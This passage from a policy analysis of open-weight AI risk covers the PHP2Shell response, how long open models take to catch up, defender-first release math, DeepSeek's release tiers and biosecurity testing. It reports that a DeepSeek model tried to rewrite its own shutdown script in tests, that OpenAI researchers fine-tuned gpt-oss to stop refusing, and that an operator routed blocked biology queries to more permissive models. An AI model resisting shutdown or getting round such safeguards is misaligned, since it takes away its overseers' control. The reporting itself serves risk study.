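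A further model by Cebrian and colleagues is more useful for understanding misuse because it includes how people react when their reports go unanswered. The model assumes that people report more when the supervisor handles a larger share of their reports, and less when it handles a smaller one. In the model, experts reported more over time and ordinary users reported less. Risks that the supervisor dealt with became rarer, while neglected ones, such as poor content moderation, returned.

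Victims of fake images are in the same position as those ordinary users. If the police pursue only the most serious cases, other victims may stop reporting. The number of recorded cases would then fall even if abuse were increasing, and officials could mistake a drop caused by their own overload for success. A team could guard against this by handling a small random sample of low-priority reports each month.

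### PHP2Shell

In the autumn of 2026, responders had to quickly repair two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. The flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside audit in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the PHP Foundation's explanation of why they left it unfixed. No one knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and each possible fix risked breaking other software or creating a new way to crash websites. The security team decided by consensus and feared making the wrong choice, and the few developers who knew that part of the code had other duties. Work on a fix stopped and restarted for months.

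AI changed the assessment. Researchers used services from Anthropic and OpenAI to examine PHP's code, and on August 11 a researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits also found them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*, researchers working with AI turned the old flaw into a working attack in two weeks. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a hosted model.

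The PHP emergency is therefore good evidence about the speed of repair but poor evidence about the marginal risk of open weights. It also shows a weakness of handling reports by priority. In 2024 a sensible supervisor would have given the flaw a low score because nobody could exploit it. Two years later the flaw was the same, but attackers had better tools. Responders need to reassess postponed problems whenever models improve.

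### From disclosure to attack and repair

| Date (2026) | Event | Time relative to the fix |
|---|---|---|
| August 11 | Calif's researcher reports the flaws | 71 days before |
| October 17 | An attempted attack reaches an Amazon decoy | 4 days before |
| October 20, 21:57 UTC | A suspicious request reaches a decoy run by the security company OffSeq | 16 hours before |
| October 21, 14:00 UTC | PHP's developers release the fix | – |
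| October 21, 16:21 UTC | A second type of attack reaches OffSeq's decoys | 2 hours 21 minutes after |
| October 24 | A researcher's decoy records a successful attack | 3 days after |
| October 25 | The security company Dream discovers a campaign that had taken over 25 servers | 4 days after |
| October 29 | Deadline for US federal agencies to install the fix | 8 days after |

The attack times come from findings by Amazon and the decoy operators, and from OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026). Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) collects many of the findings from Amazon and the decoy operators. Amazon could not tell how the first attacker learned of the flaws, or whether that attempt would have worked on a real server. OffSeq's decoys cannot be taken over, so they record only attempts.

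The first attempted attack came four days before the flaw was publicly disclosed. At least one attacker therefore seems to have started before disclosure, which responders often treat as the start of the race.

Secrecy broke down in the last days. Rumours spread on social media, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, which kept circulating after the company deleted it. PHP's developers brought their disclosure forward by a day. Then Chainguard, a company that had received the fix in advance so it could prepare its customers, published the fix before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study it while everyone else waited for it.

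Chainguard's chief executive answered that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. Amazon did see several apparent attackers between 02:00 and 08:00 UTC on the day of release, which partly supports Chainguard. But if those attacks failed, publishing the fix early may have helped the attackers more than anyone else, and the available evidence can't settle whether it did.

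The fix took 71 days even though it was the developers' top priority from August 11. Some operators installed it within hours, and others never did. The hosting company DreamHost said it had updated its entire network by the day after the release. Other operators spent the first day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

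Many servers will never get a fix, because PHP's developers release fixes only for version 8.2 and later, while the flaws go back to version 5.4. VirusTotal, a service that analyses malicious software, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them with versions that no longer receive updates. Greig also reports that the security group Cisco Talos estimates about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a fix. If so, there would be no median repair time, because half of the systems would never be repaired.

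### Outages and strained responders

Repairing software can itself interrupt a service. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on October 21, some before they could install the fix. This can be reasonable. If a company would lose one hour of business by going offline for an hour and 200 hours of business from a break-in, closing the site makes sense when the chance of a break-in during that hour exceeds 0.5 percent. But a responder who counted only successful attacks would miss the business lost while sites were offline.

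Fear of outages also helped cause the emergency. In 2024, PHP's developers postponed a fix partly because it might have broken other people's software. A faster process would cause more of these failures unless someone paid for enough testing to prevent them.

PHP had very little spare capacity. In May 2026, the PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded team to improve security across PHP's open-source software. One engineer led it in a six-month full-time post, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. The Foundation created the team partly because AI-generated reports of flaws were putting more pressure on volunteers, according to daily.dev. Constantin (2026) reports in *A structural failure* that, after the emergency, the Foundation called the two-year delay "a structural failure" and asked companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security.

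PHP was one of several urgent cases. So many critical flaws became public that month, including some in the software-development platform GitLab, that people began calling it "Black October". Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain. He takes this as a sign that the system was working (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*).

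The queue model suggests that a team that can handle ten cases a week and receives 9.5 is still coping, but that 6 percent more cases would overload it. Strain shows that responders are near their limit, but not whether they have passed it. Weekly counts of open cases would show whether they have.

### Why so few known break-ins?

The security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks exploiting the PHP flaws by October 29, according to Greig's *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (2026). Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) reports that the attacker broke into 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, then stole credentials from a US government-affiliated organisation. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026)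 reports that attackers accessed password data and two-factor authentication secrets at a European government body.

Still, this was far from the disaster people had feared. At the end of October, Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that the world had largely averted a wave of mass website hacks. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

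The rapid response is one explanation, and another is that the attack was hard to carry out on a busy website. A computer scientist Tsai links to says the attack must reach the same slot on the server repeatedly, which is easy on a test machine but hard when other visitors keep changing the order. Wiz had found no public attack that worked on any target, although some of its partners had privately described attacks that worked on several.

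A third possibility is that many break-ins remain undiscovered. Dream found the campaign through the attacker's own files, including logs and about 40 scripts, which not every attacker leaves behind. The small number of known cases could also be due to chance, so it does not show that the response contained the problem. A flaw that was easier to exploit would have been a harder test, because attackers began before the fix and half of the servers may never receive it.

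Attackers also used AI. Dream found Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, installed on the attacker's infrastructure along with an AI-powered attack platform, but this does not show which steps AI performed. Nothing published about these break-ins establishes that an open-weight model made them possible.

### Was an open Mythos harmless?

A few weeks before Black October, Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos, a hosted model Anthropic announced in April 2026, had been open-weight. The open model GLM-5.3 had since reached similar hacking ability, and more than a month after its release there was little public evidence of much change. Lambert expected open models to accelerate existing trends in computer crime without a sudden jump in risk.

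After the October flaws, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word. Software companies would have to change how they work, at considerable expense. Lambert also distinguished between a period when companies must work much harder to protect their users and one when public infrastructure fails. So far, the first description fitted better.

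The way attacks work gives the argument some support, because finding a flaw is only one of several steps and defenders can interrupt any of them. Epoch AI, a research group, used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it with the Firefox browser. An attacker would still have to get victims to visit the site.

But a quiet month is weak evidence. Investigators seldom identify the model behind an attack, so attackers could have been using GLM-5.3 without anyone knowing. Some intrusions also take much longer than a month to discover.

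### Open models as extra capacity for defenders

Lambert's broader view is that open models provide balance between attackers and defenders. In the queue model, attackers with better tools raise the arrival rate, λ, and defenders with better tools raise the team's capacity, μ. If 9.5 cases arrive each week at a team that can handle ten, and open models raise both numbers by 20 percent, the average time to resolve a case falls slightly, from 2 weeks to 1.7. If arrivals rise by 20 percent and capacity by only 10 percent, the team faces 11.4 cases a week with a capacity of 11, and the backlog grows without limit. Whether open models help a busy team therefore depends on how much they raise arrivals relative to capacity, which nobody has measured.

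Open models can help defenders, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July 2026 break-in after hosted models had refused. The log contained more than 17,000 events, which would have taken a person about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, to read at one minute per event.

The example is also limited as evidence. By the company's own account, the open model sped up the investigation but did not discover the intrusion. The developers of the hosted models could prevent such refusals by approving security teams in advance, although Hugging Face would still have had to send stolen credentials to an outsider. Because the intruders were not open-weight models, the case cannot be used to compare how much open models help attackers and defenders.

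A more general reason for defenders to have open models is that different models find different flaws. The security company Echo gave the same three open-source projects to Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that they produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct potential issues by removing repeats, false alarms and harmless behaviour. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

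The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many issues remain, by the method used earlier for unknown victims. Together the models made 143 identifications, or about 48 each, and any two models shared about eight on average. If each model had found 48 issues independently of the others, there would be about 300 issues in total (48 × 48 ÷ 8), and the three models would have missed well over half of them. The estimate would be too high if each model specialises in different kinds of flaw, and too low if all three tend to find the easy ones.

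So a company that fixes everything a hosted model finds may still be vulnerable to an attacker using GLM-5.3. Because the model's weights are public, the company can reduce this risk by running GLM-5.3 on its own code. Defenders gain even more if they can check their code before attackers get a comparable model, though that depends on how long open models take to catch up.

The same study shows how much work the extra findings create. Someone had to sort through 446 of them to arrive at 121, and the developers of each project would then have to check those, repair the code and test it. An open model can help with much of that work, but it cannot update the hundreds of thousands of servers that still run unsupported versions of PHP. The owners of those servers may not know that they run PHP at all.

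## The warning time before open models catch up

Open-weight models take time to match abilities first seen in closed models. This lag, which NTIA calls the policymaking runway, gives defenders advance warning. If a hosted model starts finding serious flaws in web browsers, people will probably be able to download a model that does the same before long. Browser makers have until then to prepare, and they can start before anyone notices misuse.

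### Measuring the gap

An analyst can measure the gap by taking a new open model's score on a test, finding the first closed model that scored at least as high, and subtracting the release dates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that the closed model GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

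By then another closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. Nobody could tell in June 2026 how long open models would take to reach that score, because this kind of gap can be calculated only after they catch up. Recent figures therefore omit abilities that open models are unusually slow to match, much as figures on detection omit undetected outbreaks.

An analyst can instead measure how long ago the best closed model was only as capable as the best open model is today. This gap grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open model. If GLM-5.2 had remained the best open model for two months after its release, the gap would have risen from 3.4 months to 5.4, even though no ability took longer to become public.

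Epoch AI measures the gap in general ability with an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* lists separate results for hacking and for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute also tests models on hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the institute's latest result, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares it with an earlier one.

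| Ability | Who measured it | Period or date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General | Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General, GLM-5.2 only | yaroslavvb | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Hacking | UK AI Security Institute | January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking | UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 only | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
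| Furniture assembly | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |

Open models seem to take longer to catch up in hacking than in general ability, so the average gap is a poor guide to any one danger. The measured gap also depends on the tests. If the questions are public, developers may have trained their models on them, which can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is.

It is unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is growing or shrinking. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a slight widening since October 2025, while the British figures for hacking show a narrowing. Neither change is large, and there are so few leading open models that one early or late release can shift an average by weeks. The institute's 2025 range also comes from internal tests without a public breakdown by model. Its longer tests in 2026 used only a handful of simulated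 networks, and it considers them weaker evidence than its 70 narrower tasks. Four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for hacking, but the data are too limited to tell whether next year's figure will be shorter.

An open model that scores as well as the best closed models may also be too large for many people to run. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access, but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialised processors. A state agency can obtain those more easily than a lone offender. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card match frontier models within a year, so the warning time for misuse on home computers may be several months longer.

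Models also differ widely in price. Commey reports that, at advertised prices, a long hacking test costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although each DeepSeek run may achieve less. These prices exclude the attacker's labour and other costs.

### What changes the length of the warning

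Developers can shorten the gap by distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to give similar answers. The technique is common. When DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, for example, it also published six smaller distilled models. A developer can also distill a competitor's hosted model, copying some of its abilities without repeating all the work behind them.

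Distillation requires answers from the stronger model, so competitors can't do much of it until they have access to that model. Defenders therefore learn of a new ability from the same release that lets competitors start copying it. None of the gap measurements shows how much of the catching up is due to distillation.

Adversaries can also steal weights, buy access through intermediaries, develop their own model or wait for a foreign release. Commey gives each route a constant rate, the average number of successes a year if attempts continued indefinitely, and adds the rates together. Commey assumes a total of 0.95 for capable adversaries, which makes the average wait 1/0.95 years, or about 12.6 months. Suppose, using a split invented here for illustration, that independent development contributes 0.5, distillation 0.25 and theft 0.2. Stopping all distillation would then lower the total to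 0.7 and lengthen the wait to about 17 months.

A slowdown by closed developers could also shorten the warning time. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If open developers keep their pace, a two-month pause could cut a lead of four to seven months by up to two months. The pause may still be worthwhile, but defenders would have less time between seeing the next dangerous ability in a closed model and its arrival in a model anyone can download.

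Earlier disclosure to governments lengthens the warning time. Developers use some models internally before any public release. One was the OpenAI research model mainly responsible for the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. If a company has a model for two months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after release, a government told at the start has six months to prepare. The American order of June 2026 provides for at most 30 days of early government access.

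### Are the defences ready in time?

Warning time helps only if defenders finish before it runs out. Let *a* be the time they take to recognise the new ability and decide what to do, *b* the time to build a defence, *c* the time to put it into use, and *g* the gap. The defence is ready in time if

a + b + c < g

Suppose software developers recognise a threat after 30 days, take 71 days to produce a fix, as PHP's developers did, and users take another 30 to install it. The total of 131 days is about nine days too long if open models catch up in four months, but leaves nearly three months to spare if they take seven. Systems that never receive a fix will still be vulnerable when open models catch up, however long that takes.

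The last stage of defence can be the most dangerous, because a security fix that is public but has not yet reached users can help attackers. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to develop its Firefox attacks from such fixes, and attacks on six releases cost about $1,000 each.

The warning time is too short to pass a new law and bring it into force. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave American platforms a year to prepare for its removal duty, which is longer than any gap in the table. Governments that want such laws to be ready in time therefore have to pass them before they know which model will make them necessary.

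### A head start for defenders

A developer can also create warning time by delaying the release of its own weights. It might first give the model to selected defenders, such as browser makers and hospital security teams, and publish it after a fixed wait, τ. Commey calls this a defender-first window and calculates how often it would work.

The head start succeeds only if the selected defenders have protection in place before capable adversaries obtain an adequate substitute and before the public release. Commey assumes that defenders put protection in place at a constant rate μ, and that adversaries obtain a substitute at a constant rate λ. If μ is 2 per year, defenders take half a year on average to put protection in place.

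1. The probability that defenders finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt.
2. The probability that adversaries still have no substitute at time t is e^(−λt).
3. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole wait gives

∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λ)t)dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The first factor, μ/(μ + λ), is the probability that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the probability that at least one side finishes before the public release.

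With μ at 2, λ at 0.95 and a wait of half a year, the first factor is 0.68 and the second is 0.77, so the defenders have about a 52 percent chance of success. Adversaries finish first in 25 percent of cases. In the other 23 percent, neither side has finished by the defenders' deadline, when the developer publishes the weights.

The next table keeps λ at 0.95 and varies the other two quantities.

| Average time defenders need | 3-month wait | 6-month wait | 12-month wait | No public release |
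|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (μ = 1) | 20% | 32% | 44% | 51% |
| 6 months (μ = 2) | 35% | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months (μ = 4) | 57% | 74% | 80% | 81% |

Doubling the wait from six months to a year raises the chance of success from 52 to 64 percent, while doubling the defenders' speed instead raises it to 74 percent. Faster defense also doesn't make people wait longer for the model. Spending on testing and installing fixes may therefore achieve more than a longer embargo. Commey gives an extreme case in which defenders take two years on average and adversaries take three months. A one-year wait then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and even an indefinite wait would barely improve on that.

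Nobody has measured either rate. Commey's own baseline for μ is 2.5, which would give a 60 percent chance with a half-year wait. At the value used for λ, adversaries would need more than a year on average, but open models have recently matched closed ones at hacking in four to seven months. The two figures measure different things, since adversaries may need more time to put a model to use, or may have found another route before its release. If λ is too low, though, the percentages in the table are too high.

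The assumption of constant rates also affects the result. If the next open model is six months away and adversaries take six months on average, defenders with a μ of 2 succeed 43 percent of the time. If adversaries always take exactly six months, because they wait for that model, defenders succeed 63 percent of the time. Defenders don't have constant rates either, because a fix is very unlikely to be ready on the first day.

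The formula also defines success as protecting one representative defender. If the selected companies secure their own systems but thousands of hospitals get nothing, most potential victims gain no head start. The formula also omits fixes that fail and leaks from the selected companies, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Commey also makes a case against keeping models closed. Capable adversaries may find substitutes faster than ordinary defenders do. A state agency can steal weights or buy access under a false name, while a small hospital has neither the staff nor the legal right to do so. Withholding a model could therefore delay the hospital more than the agency.

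In Commey's baseline, capable adversaries obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders spread across many organisations do so at 0.70. After a year of withholding, the probability of having a substitute is 1 − e^(−0.95), or 61 percent, for adversaries and 50 percent for defenders. Publishing the model at the start would have raised both figures to 100 percent, a gain of 39 percentage points for adversaries and 50 for defenders.

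The argument depends on adversaries being faster than defenders. This is plausible when the defenders are small organisations, but less so when they are large software companies that get early access from developers. In another of Commey's examples, where defenders have a rate of 1.5 and adversaries 0.2, publishing adds about 3.7 times as much for adversaries as for defenders.

The refusals Hugging Face met while investigating its break-in partly support the claim that defenders wait longer than adversaries. But the company soon switched to an open model, so the case does not show that this is generally true.

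Counting casual offenders can reverse the conclusion. They have almost no way to steal or imitate a closed model, so publishing raises their access by nearly the full 100 points. Suppose that full access for defenders prevents 100 units of harm and full access for capable adversaries causes 100. Publishing then prevents 50 units over the year and causes 39. It still does more good than harm if casual offenders cause another 5 units, but not if they cause 20. Any lasting loss from weights that nobody can recall would add to the harm.

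Safeguards that experts can remove may still reduce harm by casual offenders, so Commey treats weights with safeguards as a separate option from weights with few restrictions. This view of removable safeguards seems too favourable given the spread of ready-made uncensored models. In the baseline, safeguards deter 62 percent of casual misuse, but this figure too is an assumption.

Commey then compares four policies on a scale that combines benefits and harms, with these results at the baseline values:

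| Policy | Welfare score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Defenders first, then public release with safeguards | −1.067 |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 |
| Hosted or restricted access only | −1.459 |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | −1.955 |

The top two are nearly equal. The best wait in this calculation is 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum Commey allowed, and Commey warns against treating it as a recommendation. Open models have recently caught up at hacking in four to seven months, so this wait is three to five times as long.

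Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came first in 44 percent, the defender-first window in 31 percent, restricted access in 18 percent and release with few restrictions in 7 percent. These shares are not probabilities that each policy is right, and they changed with the ranges Commey used for the assumptions. Restricted access came first in only 8 percent of combinations when the ranges were narrower and 32 percent when they were wider. It also did much better when Commey assumed more casual misuse, coming first in 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38 percent in the highest quarter.

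The calculation doesn't determine which policy a government should choose, but it does imply that a company delaying a release in the name of defence should have to show who is using the time and how far they have got. Commey recommends tying the wait to milestones such as tested fixes and protected systems. With a fixed date, the developer would release the model even if the defenders had accomplished nothing.

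### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for deciding when to release weights. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), an article for the technology site Zhidongxi, covers it in detail. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights but set conditions for its most capable models.

The company approves hosted access to a model separately from publication of its weights. It assesses each model in four areas: computer attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. In each area, it compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns a tier.

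| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | Analysis showing a documented margin of safety below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

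The red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. It sets them with reference to a framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation. For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after release and considers publishing in stages.

DeepSeek also tests every candidate for open release without the external filters that protect its hosted service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that in tests by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without filters and 12 percent with them. A release decision based on the 12 percent figure would have underestimated the risk of the downloadable version.

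If a developer publishes an L3 model, open models reach the closed frontier in that area and defenders get no warning. The stricter rule for L3 releases therefore applies where it matters most. An L2 release leaves some warning, but the policy sets no minimum. If a closed model reaches a new level on March 1, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker model as L2 in April, giving software developers only a month to prepare. Requiring that closed models have had the ability for at least six months before an open release would give defenders a period they could plan around.

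A model's tier also depends on what competitors have released, so a model that is L2 in December becomes L1 once another company publishes a stronger one. Holding it back would then protect few people, so this fits the marginal-risk argument. DeepSeek's assessments also record a model's cumulative contribution to risk, which could reveal the gradual increase that comparisons with the latest model miss. But none of the listed conditions requires outside defenders to have finished preparing.

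After release, DeepSeek will follow public reports and research about its models and accept complaints through a published contact. This monitoring is limited because someone else must first notice the misuse and connect it with a DeepSeek model.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how strictly DeepSeek applies the policy. The company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and, according to ChinaTechNews, has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from teams such as safety, legal and product. The committee can invite outside experts, but the company decides on its own releases.

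DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by December 4, according to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网). Guancha gives no reason. DeepSeek may be revising the policy, or it may have withdrawn it or published it too early.

### The debate in China

Many Chinese developers worried that DeepSeek was preparing to stop publishing its models. Guancha (观察者网) disagrees, citing the company's opening statement in favour of open weights, and describes the policy as a safety boundary. Either view could be right, because the effect depends on how the committee judges the first L3 model. The policy will change little if the committee approves every L3 model, but if it approves none, DeepSeek's best models will be available only as hosted services whenever they match the closed frontier in a risk area.

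Other Chinese commentators are more concerned with enforcement. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and 程 asks how DeepSeek will quantify its margin of safety. Guancha reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced measures to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models because of the risks of open release.

The Chinese government has so far supported open weights. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, conclude that this support has contributed substantially to the success of Chinese open models, but they see no guarantee that it will continue. The government's 2025 plan for global AI governance promotes open-source communities across borders. Its generative AI rules mainly cover services offered to the public in China, where providers have duties on content, privacy and security. The rules give officials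 no way to recall copies of models abroad.

The Chinese government could still block a model before its release. Tech Policy Press reasons that because officials let companies publish DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, they did not consider the risk unacceptable. That seems likely, though it assumes that officials examined the risk before each release. They may also have given more weight to the commercial and diplomatic benefits than to the risk, and a serious attack on Chinese systems could change their assessment.

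These decisions affect defenders everywhere, because most capable open-weight models come from China. The warning time for an ability ends when the first developer publishes a model that has it. If four companies would wait seven months and a fifth would wait two, defenders have two months. DeepSeek can therefore lengthen the warning time by delaying a model only if no competitor is ready to publish an equally capable one. A Chinese government rule that covered every developer in the country would have a much larger effect, but only on models they had not yet published.

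## Misuse in which the first case is already a disaster

With most kinds of misuse, responders learn what to do from the early cases. When fraudsters start cloning voices, the first victims' reports show how the calls work and which checks at the bank failed. If investigators need 50 cases to identify the model, as in the earlier example, and each victim loses €5,000, those victims lose €250,000 in total, but what responders learn from their cases may protect thousands of other people.

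The first successful use of a weapon made from a pathogen that spreads between people could start a pandemic. A government might reasonably wait for a few cases of fraud before acting, but waiting for a few of these attacks could mean several pandemics. It therefore has to decide what to do before any such attack has occurred.

### How little an empty record proves

Suppose three years pass without a known biological attack aided by an open model. A short calculation shows how far that record would support the conclusion that the danger is small.

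1. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a month, the probability of seeing none in *n* months is e^(−λn).
2. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a quiet record would have only a 5 percent chance, so e^(−λn) = 0.05.
3. Solving for λ gives −ln(0.05)/n, and since −ln(0.05) is 2.996,

upper bound ≈ 3/n

After 36 months without an attack, the bound is 3/36 per month, or one attack every 12 months. The record doesn't make that rate likely, but it can't rule it out. A limit of one case a year would be reassuring for a minor kind of fraud. Officials would need 300 years without an attack to establish, with the same confidence, that attacks happen less than once a century. Even once a century may be too often, because if each attack killed a million people, the average toll would be 10,000 deaths a year.

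The situation is worse than this, because quiet months count only if the dangerous ability was available during them. If the first open model that could give serious help appeared four months ago, *n* is 4 and the bound is nine attacks a year, even if there were no attacks in the decades before. Officials might also fail to recognise an attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) notes that if a virus already circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. If investigators recognise only half of all attacks, the bound doubles.

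There may well be other good reasons to think the rate is low, such as the rarity of biological attacks before AI and the difficulty of the laboratory work. But these reasons come from knowledge of weapons and laboratories, and three years of monitoring add very little to them.

### Looking for attempts

A monitor could look for preparations for an attack instead of the attack itself. Preparations should be more common than successful attacks, so they could provide cases to learn from before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's report is the best public account of what such monitoring finds. It describes five cases in which people used the company's hosted models for biological research that could also support weapons development.

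Anthropic does not assert that the researchers in any of the five cases intended harm. They were working scientists, and the same study of how a virus evades immunity can help someone design a vaccine or make the virus more dangerous. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A government that set a threshold for such signals would therefore have to judge many ambiguous cases, and a capable offender would try to look like an innocent researcher.

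One case also shows how companies can lose sight of misuse. An intermediary was selling access to researchers in countries that Anthropic does not serve. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests, the operator built a system that sent sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic could follow this because its own models had helped to write the code. If the researchers had instead run a downloaded model on a university computer, no company would have seen their questions.

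### OpenAI's tests before releasing gpt-oss

Neither attacks nor attempts give a reliable warning, so the decision to publish weights depends heavily on tests done beforehand. A useful test has to account for users who alter the model. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers altered the model as such a user might. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the experiment in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

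They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it on public and internal data to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch.

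The altered model scored one point higher than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models, on a test of tacit biological knowledge. It scored lower than o3 on the company's other biology tests and was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

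OpenAI labels a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. Its safety advisory group reached the same conclusion about the altered gpt-oss, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This was a much harder test than counting how often the released version refuses. But Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same hostile training. They acknowledge that this understates what those models could do. It also makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was. They could also use only the methods of 2025, and people will still have copies of gpt-oss when better methods exist.

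### The rising baseline

Later developers have relied mainly on comparison with other open models. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers an open programming model from Meta. The model scored at or below the level of three comparable open models on biological and chemical tests, so Meta's evaluators thought its release unlikely to add to catastrophic risk. One of the three was gpt-oss-120b, whose own release had needed justifying a little earlier.

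The most extensive recent comparison is in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November with the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI ran 13 open models through SecureBio's tests. The table shows the share of questions each model answered correctly.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
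| Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Practical virology, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the last test, even though each expert answered only questions suited to their own field. The weakest model scored 48.3 percent. Society has largely lost whatever protection it once had from the scarcity of this kind of written advice.

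Reflection AI nonetheless rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", its term for no material change compared with similar open models. The rating is reasonable by that standard, but a developer would reach it whether all 13 models were harmless or all were dangerous. Only a comparison with people who have no AI model can distinguish these two cases.

Government tests have not shown whether open models answer sensitive biology questions correctly. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that this open model answered such questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than other Chinese models. It did not measure whether the answers were correct. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American study of a stronger model, focused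 on hacking.

### Trials with people

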